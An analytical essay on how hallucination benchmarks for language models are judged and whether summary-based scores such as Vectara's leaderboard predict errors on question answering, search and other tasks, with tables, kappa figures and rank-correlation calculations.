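The annotator flagged 153 (51%) of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 (99%). They agreed on 156 answers, or 52%, but a judge that flagged 99% of answers at random would agree with this annotator 51% of the time (0.99 × 0.51 for answers that both flag, plus 0.01 × 0.49 for answers that neither does). Kappa is therefore (0.52 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.02, almost no better than chance. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 and the annotator agreed on 243 answers, or 81%, and kappa rose to 0.62. The two human annotators had a kappa of 0.81 with each other.

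The table adds up the errors over all three models' answers. The range of kappa covers the three models separately.

| Judge and prompt | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 381 | 4 | 0.02–0.31 |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 76 | 47 | 0.62–0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 84 | 43 | 0.69–0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 54 | 58 | 0.71–0.76 |

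With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged three-quarters of the correct answers. It roughly followed the prompt, so this doesn't make it a bad judge. If the whole reference is "Paris", almost any answer of a sentence or two contains something the reference doesn't support.

Claude Opus 4.7 changed little, apparently because it accepted most true additions even when prompted not to. That helped it here, where the annotator was judging factual correctness, but it would be a fault in a strict check against the source. Valjakka and colleagues did not collect human labels for the strict criterion, so their results can't show which model would do better at that. They also don't explain why the two models differed.

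Two further tests suggest that the criterion caused the false alarms. The factual-correctness prompt was longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, so the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a structured faithfulness prompt and a brief factual-correctness prompt. Changing the criterion affected the results, but changing the structure had no detectable effect. They also removed the additional material from a set of answers and repeated the strict check. The share of correct answers that were flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so the additions accounted for more than half of the false alarms.

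Even with a better prompt, the judge model needs enough factual knowledge to recognize false claims. With the factual-correctness prompt, the small model Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral-7B's answers, more than it missed with the faithfulness prompt. It could follow the rule, since it had passed a test with six simple cases, but it presumably lacked the knowledge to identify which of the added details were false.

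Valjakka and colleagues also tried an entailment model, trained partly on the same collections of labelled text pairs as Vectara's first detector. At its standard cut-off, it flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers. Such a model can check a summary because the source document is supposed to support everything the summary says. A reference answer of one or two words isn't meant to support everything in a longer answer, so comparing the two with this model is nearly useless for finding factual errors.

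### Which rule fits which purpose

Source-only checking is the right test when the reader will rely on the summary instead of the document, as with a contract, a patient's notes or a witness statement. Even a true addition can then cause harm, because the reader will attribute it to the source. Source-only checking also suits many of the RAG systems that Vectara sells, since a business that wants answers from its own documents has reason to object if the model fills gaps from memory. The prompt should tell the model to use only the source, so that the test doesn't penalise it for breaking a rule it wasn't given.

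For claims about what a document contains, faithfulness and factuality are the same. If the document is unpublished or private, there may also be nothing else to check the claims against. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had the five models write abstracts of *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* before its release and found eight errors, such as "eight metrics" where the paper has seven. No website could have shown how many metrics the paper used.

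A summary that explains a subject to newcomers needs a different test. Its readers benefit from true background, so only distortions of the source and false additions should count as errors. The same applies to answers to open questions, because the reference is a short answer key that nobody intended to be complete. An evaluator measuring a model's truthfulness also can't count a true addition such as "Jean-Claude" as an error.

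Many evaluators want a summary test to serve more than one of these purposes. They could report distortions, false additions and true additions separately, which would take less work than fact-checking every sentence. In Ding and colleagues' collection, the document supported about three-quarters of the 2,044 sentences, leaving fewer than 500 to look up. Evaluators would be unable to confirm or refute some additions, and these would need their own category. They would also have to say how much background knowledge they assume, because a reader needs to know some golf to recognize "six green jackets" and "six Masters titles" as the same claim.

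## Does a summarisation score predict errors on other tasks?

A company might use Vectara's ranking to choose a model for a customer-service chatbot, even though the chatbot will mostly answer questions. Someone who wants to ask a model about history might use it too, although the model will have no document to work from. Both assume that a model that makes few errors in summaries will also make few in their task. The assumption could hold even if the published percentages are wrong, because people comparing models mostly need to know which is better.

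### How a model can score well on summaries

Vectara concedes that a model can get a perfect score by copying from the source document, as do Tamber and colleagues. Tamber and colleagues still think summaries are a promising test because models keep making errors in them, so evidently few models rely on copying alone. But copying works for hardly any other task. It doesn't help a model answer a question that requires combining two passages, and it isn't possible when the model has no document.

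Source-only checking also doesn't penalise omissions. The invented article about the Harbour Street clinic reported that the clinic opened in 2012, has 40 beds and will stop taking emergency patients in March. A summary that gives only the year and the number of beds contains no hallucination, but it omits the most important fact, that the clinic will stop taking emergency patients. Because the check covers only claims in the summary, deleting a claim can remove an error but will almost never add one. The score therefore doesn't reward a model for including the most important fact, and including it risks an error if it is hard to state correctly.

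Distorted emphasis is harder to define but has the same effect. A report on a drug trial might describe a modest benefit and three deaths. If a summary spends four sentences on the benefit and mentions the deaths only in a final clause, a reader could get the wrong idea of the drug even though the report may support every claim. Tamber and colleagues partly address this in their own leaderboard by counting a response as hallucinated if it fails to summarise the article in any meaningful way. This rule catches empty replies but misses a fluent summary of the less important half of an article.

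The choice of articles also affects what the score measures. Vectara's original set came from CNN, the *Daily Mail*, the BBC and Wikipedia, and models have probably seen many of those texts, or other accounts of the same events, in training. If an article agrees with what a model learned in training, the model can pay little attention to the article and still write a summary that the article supports, so a good score could come from memory rather than careful reading. Vectara's newer, private collection, which includes technical manuals and legal texts, should have less of this problem.

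### Documents that are wrong or incomplete

An evaluator can test whether a model answers from a document or from memory by supplying a document that contradicts what the model learned in training. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives the example of a text in which Google was founded in 2001. A model that answers 1998 is factually correct but has not answered from the text.

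FaithEval, a benchmark from 2024 that Bang and colleagues include in HalluLens, consists of about 4,900 questions with passages that are faulty in one of three ways:

- An unanswerable passage doesn't contain the answer, so the model should reply that the answer is unknown.
- An inconsistent set of documents supports more than one answer, and the model should notice the conflict.
- A counterfactual passage contradicts common sense or established fact, and the model should answer from the passage anyway.

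A program marks a reply as correct if it contains the expected phrase. The strict version accepts only one phrase, such as "unknown", and the lenient version also accepts phrases with a similar meaning.

Bang and colleagues report that models had serious trouble with all three. Models often answered from common knowledge when given a counterfactual passage. When the passage was unanswerable, they frequently gave a confident wrong answer, and the resulting gap in performance ranged from 13.6% to 68.4% across chat models. More recent models were not necessarily more faithful. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but at the time the best models had summary error rates below 5% on Vectara's leaderboard.

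Accurate documents had already become much easier for the better models. HalluLens also includes ANAH 2.0, in which models answer questions from factually correct reference texts and a specially trained program checks each sentence of the answer. The best open model, Qwen1.5-14B, hallucinated in 5.3% of sentences, and the worst, LLaMA-7B, in 58.2%. The two benchmarks use different measures, so their percentages can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that performance on accurate documents is a poor guide to performance on faulty ones.

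It isn't obvious that a model should follow a counterfactual passage, and Bang and colleagues note that the developer has to decide whether instructions or facts take priority in a given application. A lawyer asking what a contract states needs the contract's wording, including any mistakes, but a patient asking about a dose does not want a misprint repeated. The best reply to the question about Google would probably give 2001 as the date in the text and add that the real date is 1998. FaithEval's program would accept that reply because it contains the expected date, but a strict summary check would count the addition as an error.

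Questions that the retrieved passage can't answer are a less debatable case, and they are common in RAG because a search often returns text about the right subject that doesn't contain the answer. Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate, and the published figures don't show whether the model was right to decline.

### Summaries compared with answers and descriptions

Tamber and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether results on summaries hold for other tasks that rely on a source. They used FaithJudge, their LLM judge that is given labelled examples, to score 12 models on four sets of material. Two sets contain articles to summarise, one from FaithBench and one from RAGTruth. The third contains questions with passages that should answer them. The fourth contains structured data about businesses from the review site Yelp, which the model uses to write an overview of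 each business. The table gives the share of responses that FaithJudge classified as hallucinated or invalid.

| Model | Summaries (FaithBench) | Summaries (RAGTruth) | Answers | Business overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 9.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.2% | 6.7% | 0.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 37.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| o3-mini | 34.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 12.0% |
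| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.9% | 14.7% | 9.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.4% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 22.0% |
| Phi-4 | 44.4% | 8.0% | 4.3% | 24.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 43.1% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 18.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.4% | 13.3% | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4% | 12.7% | 12.2% | 51.3% |

These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary material, because FaithBench consists of hard cases and Tamber and colleagues removed any RAGTruth source on which none of the original models had hallucinated.

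Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the RAGTruth summaries, but its error rate on business overviews was four times Claude's. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, tied for second on the summaries and came second from last on the overviews.

A rank correlation summarises how well two tests agree on the order of the models. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Calculated from Tamber and colleagues' counts, the correlations are:

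| | Summaries (RAGTruth) | Answers | Business overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (FaithBench) | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Summaries (RAGTruth) | | 0.67 | 0.14 |

Summarisation scores on the FaithBench articles predict errors in business overviews very well, but scores on the RAGTruth articles hardly predict them at all. The two sets of scores agree only weakly with each other (0.29), so neither is a clean measure of how well a model summarises in general.

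Chance explains part of this. Nine of the 12 models hallucinated on between 10 and 15 of the 150 RAGTruth articles. At a true rate of 10%, a model's count would commonly vary by about seven either way from one sample of articles to another, so the order of those nine is close to arbitrary. This variation pulls correlations towards zero, even if the underlying abilities are closely related. With 12 models, unrelated scores would also produce a correlation above 0.59 or below −0.59 about one time in twenty. The correlation of 0.85 is therefore fairly solid, the 0.67 is suggestive, and the other three could easily be due to chance.

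The correlation may be strong because the FaithBench articles and the business data are both difficult, which spreads out the models' scores. If so, hard summaries would predict errors on other tasks that use a source text better than easy ones, and Vectara's change to longer and more technical articles was an improvement. The judge doesn't seem to have caused the differences between the RAGTruth tasks, since its balanced accuracy was about 85% on all three.

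### FACTS Grounding and search

FACTS Grounding uses a wider range of requests. In the first version (Google DeepMind, 2024), 31.6% of the prompts asked the model to find facts in a document and 29.7% asked it to find and summarise something. The rest included requests for explanations, comparisons of concepts, and pros and cons. To succeed, a response must answer the request comprehensively and be fully attributable to the document. This makes it harder to succeed by leaving things out or copying an irrelevant passage, but a single score doesn't show whether a failed response was incomplete or unsupported.

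In December 2025, Google DeepMind combined an updated version of FACTS Grounding with three other tests in one suite. Parametric consists of closed-book questions, Search lets the model look for answers on the web, and Multimodal uses images. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives results for leading models, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* adds results for Claude Opus 4.5. Higher scores are better in this suite, unlike in the tables of hallucination rates.

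| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% |

Of these five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at working from a supplied document and the worst at answering with search. The rank correlation between the Grounding and Search scores is −0.2. A RAG system has to work from supplied documents, while a chatbot with a search tool also has to decide what to look for and which pages to trust. The two scores could therefore differ even if every model read the pages it found equally well.

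By March 2026, newer models led these tests. According to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.2 was first on Grounding with 76.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was first on Search with 85.6% and on Parametric with 78.9%. Even the best model at working from a document failed on almost a quarter of the requests, compared with error rates of around 1% on Vectara's original articles.

### From summaries to memory: four models from 2024

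Vectara claimed more broadly that errors in summaries indicate how truthful a model is overall. HalluLens allows a small test of this claim because, for four models, it reports both its own closed-book results and Vectara's summary error rates from December 2024. The numbers in brackets are ranks, with 1 for the lowest error rate.

| Model | Errors in summaries | Wrong, of short questions answered | Invented names accepted |
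|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5% (1) | 45.2% (2) | 42.3% (4) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.9% (2) | 26.8% (1) | 6.9% (1) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.0% (3) | 50.2% (4) | 40.8% (3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4% (4) | 48.4% (3) | 13.2% (2) |

With no ties, the formula for the rank correlation is

```
ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))
```

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The sign Σ means that the squared differences are added up. For summaries and short questions, each model's rank differs by one:

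```
Σd² = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4

ρ   = 1 − (6 × 4) / (4 × 15) = 0.6
```

For summaries and invented names, the ranks differ by three, one, zero and two:

```
Σd² = 9 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 14

ρ   = 1 − (6 × 14) / (4 × 15) = −0.4
```

Models that made fewer errors in summaries tended to be wrong less often on short questions, but they were slightly more likely to describe things that don't exist. GPT-4o had by far the best summary score and accepted more invented names than any other model.

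Four models are too few to prove much, however. There are only 24 ways to order them, and five of those give a correlation of 0.6 or more, so two unrelated tests would produce a correlation that high about one time in five. Three of the models also come from the same developer. Llama-3.1-405B and Llama-3.3-70B differ by only a tenth of a percentage point on summaries, or about one summary. If they swapped ranks, the correlation with short questions would fall from 0.6 to zero, and with invented names from −0.4 to −0.8.

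The choice of closed-book measure makes an even larger difference. HalluLens also reports the share of claims in long answers that Wikipedia supports, and the share of short questions that a model answers wrongly, counting those it declines in the total.

| Closed-book measure | Rank correlation with summary errors |
|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 1.0 |
| Wrong, of short questions answered | 0.6 |
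| Invented names accepted | −0.4 |
| Wrong, of all short questions | −0.8 |

Supporters of summary tests could cite the first row and critics the last, though both rows cover the same four models and the same benchmark. Of the four measures, long answers are the most like summaries, because the model writes several sentences and a program checks the individual claims. The perfect agreement on long answers is consistent with a general tendency to add unsupported detail, but four unrelated scores would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24.

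The sample also excludes weak models. On Vectara's test in December 2024, Gemma-1.1-2B hallucinated in 27.8% of its summaries and Qwen2.5-0.5B in 25.2%. Models that small would very probably also do badly on closed-book questions, and including them would raise the correlation on short questions. Bang and colleagues regard the summary test as most useful for small models, because the best models made almost no errors that it could detect. A summary score can therefore distinguish a poor model from a good one but be nearly useless for choosing between two good ones, which is what most people want from a leaderboard.

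### The same comparison for newer models

The five models in the FACTS table give a more recent comparison, though Grounding covers more than summaries. Their ranks on Grounding and Parametric differ by one, two, two, one and two places:

```
Σd² = 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 14

ρ   = 1 − (6 × 14) / (5 × 24) = 0.3
```

This correlation is weakly positive and just as fragile as the earlier result. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are only 0.6 percentage points apart on Grounding, well within the margin of error of about two points on each score, and if they swapped places the correlation would double to 0.6. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 30.6% on Parametric doesn't mean that it answered the other 69.4% of questions wrongly, because accuracy gives no credit for abstaining and Claude models have declined a large share of the questions on similar tests.

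Comparing successive models from one developer is more informative. Between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, scores rose by 13 points for answers from memory and by 20 points for answers with search. The Grounding score, which measures how reliably a model keeps to a given document, fell by about five points, and the margins of error on the two Grounding scores don't overlap. Anyone judging the change by Grounding alone would have concluded that the model had got worse.

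OpenAI's models differ in a similar way. GPT-5 scored 69.6% on Grounding and the older o3 only 36.2%, but their averages on the other three FACTS tests are almost the same, at 59.2% and 57.3%. These averages are calculated from the Grounding score and the overall FACTS score, which is the average of all four tests.

Vectara's own test provides similar evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked first on it in November 2025 but had ranked last on Haas and colleagues' closed-book test. Gemini 3 Pro did far better than Flash-Lite on the closed-book test and far worse on summaries. The same month, Artificial Analysis launched its own closed-book test, AA-Omniscience, on which Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates and Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy. On Vectara's summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5 all had hallucination rates above 10%. A model could therefore have a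 high rate on summaries and still be cautious about unfamiliar questions or know many of the answers.

No summary ranking could predict every measure of how truthfully models answer from memory, because these closed-book measures rank models differently. In the current edition of Artificial Analysis's test, different models have the highest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate, so a summary test that ranked models exactly by accuracy would get their order by hallucination rate wrong.

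HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* reports tests of 37 Chinese and American models on both factual errors and departures from the supplied context. Two versions of GPT-5 came first and second in the combined ranking, with the Claude 4 Opus models close behind. That ranking doesn't show whether models that make more of one kind of error also make more of the other. Correlating the 37 models' separate scores would provide much stronger evidence on this than four or five models can.

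### Reading, recalling and abstaining

The scores are likely to differ because the tasks require different abilities. To summarise an article, a model has to read it and report it accurately, whereas a closed-book question requires it to recall a fact it has learned, or recognise that it can't and decline. Small models store less knowledge, and recall depends on stored knowledge much more than summarising does. This is presumably why Flash-Lite can be so good at summarising and so poor at closed-book questions.

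Abstention has an even larger effect on some closed-book scores. In HalluLens, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B were wrong about equally often when they answered short questions, but the larger model gave five times as many wrong answers in total because it declined far less often. Declining is rarely the right response on a summary test, because the article is in the prompt. A developer could therefore greatly change a model's closed-book error rate by training it to decline more or fewer questions, without affecting its summaries.

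Errors of memory and errors about a supplied text may also have different warning signs. Hajji and colleagues tested ways of detecting hallucinations from a model's uncertainty, using six open models. They used the short questions and invented names from HalluLens to test for errors of memory, and FaithEval's counterfactual and inconsistent passages and SQuAD 2.0, where half the questions can't be answered from the passage, to test for errors about a supplied text.

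One of the methods, semantic entropy, works by asking the same question repeatedly and grouping the answers by meaning. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then

```
entropy = −Σ p × log p
```

If a model gives ten different birthdays in ten attempts, the entropy is 2.3, a strong sign that it is guessing, while ten identical answers give an entropy of zero. Hajji and colleagues found that methods of this kind were effective at detecting errors of memory but generally failed to detect errors about the supplied text. This is probably because a model can repeat the same unfaithful answer. If a passage gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998 every time, the entropy is zero and the method misses the error.

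Hajji and colleagues had more success detecting errors about a supplied text with a method that averages the model's attention to the tokens in the prompt as it writes. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, so low attention to the prompt suggests that the model is relying on memory instead of the passage. The six models are small by current standards, and the researchers judged most of the answers with AlignScore, a detector that also makes mistakes. Still, if a check catches one kind of error but misses the other, a developer who reduces one kind can't assume that the other has gone down too.

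The argument for a connection is that some errors share a cause, such as the tendency to fill gaps that led PaLM Chat to pad out the passage about Veeru Devgan. FaithEval's unanswerable passages probably come closest to testing this tendency, because the model has to read the passage and say that the answer is missing. A model summarising a full-length news article seldom has to deal with missing information, so the task would reveal the tendency much less often.

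### The reply that the score is meant for RAG

Vectara could answer that most of this is irrelevant to its leaderboard, which is for people who build RAG systems. The company describes the new version as a leaderboard for RAG and agentic RAG, in which the model also decides what to search for. A business whose chatbot answers only from its own manuals has little reason to care how many basketball statistics a model has memorised. It may even prefer a model that stores fewer facts, since that model has less to add to what the manuals say.

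This is a good defence of the narrower claim. FaithJudge's results for questions with supplied passages come closest here to a direct test of it, and they correlated positively with the results for both sets of summaries (0.44 and 0.67). Someone who knew nothing else about two models would do better to pick the one with fewer errors in summaries than to pick at random. The choice would still be uncertain, because the correlation for business overviews was either strong or negligible depending on the articles.

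The defence also depends on the search working well. Vectara's 2023 launch post limited its claim to systems with accurate search results, and the newer evidence doesn't contradict that claim. Real search results are often less accurate, and in FaithEval, models became unreliable when passages conflicted or lacked the answer. In agentic RAG the model also has to run the search, and the FACTS results suggest that how well a model uses a supplied document is a poor predictor of how well it searches.

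Vectara also found consistent differences in hallucination rates between fields such as law, medicine and finance. A hospital or law firm would therefore learn more from the results for its own field than from the overall figure.

Vectara has also made a broader claim. It opened its 2025 post introducing the new leaderboard by calling the old one a critical tool for "tracking and comparing the factuality of large language models". A customer who builds RAG systems may understand that "factuality" here means faithfulness to a supplied document, but most people who see a model's hallucination rate in a headline will assume that it applies to whatever they ask.
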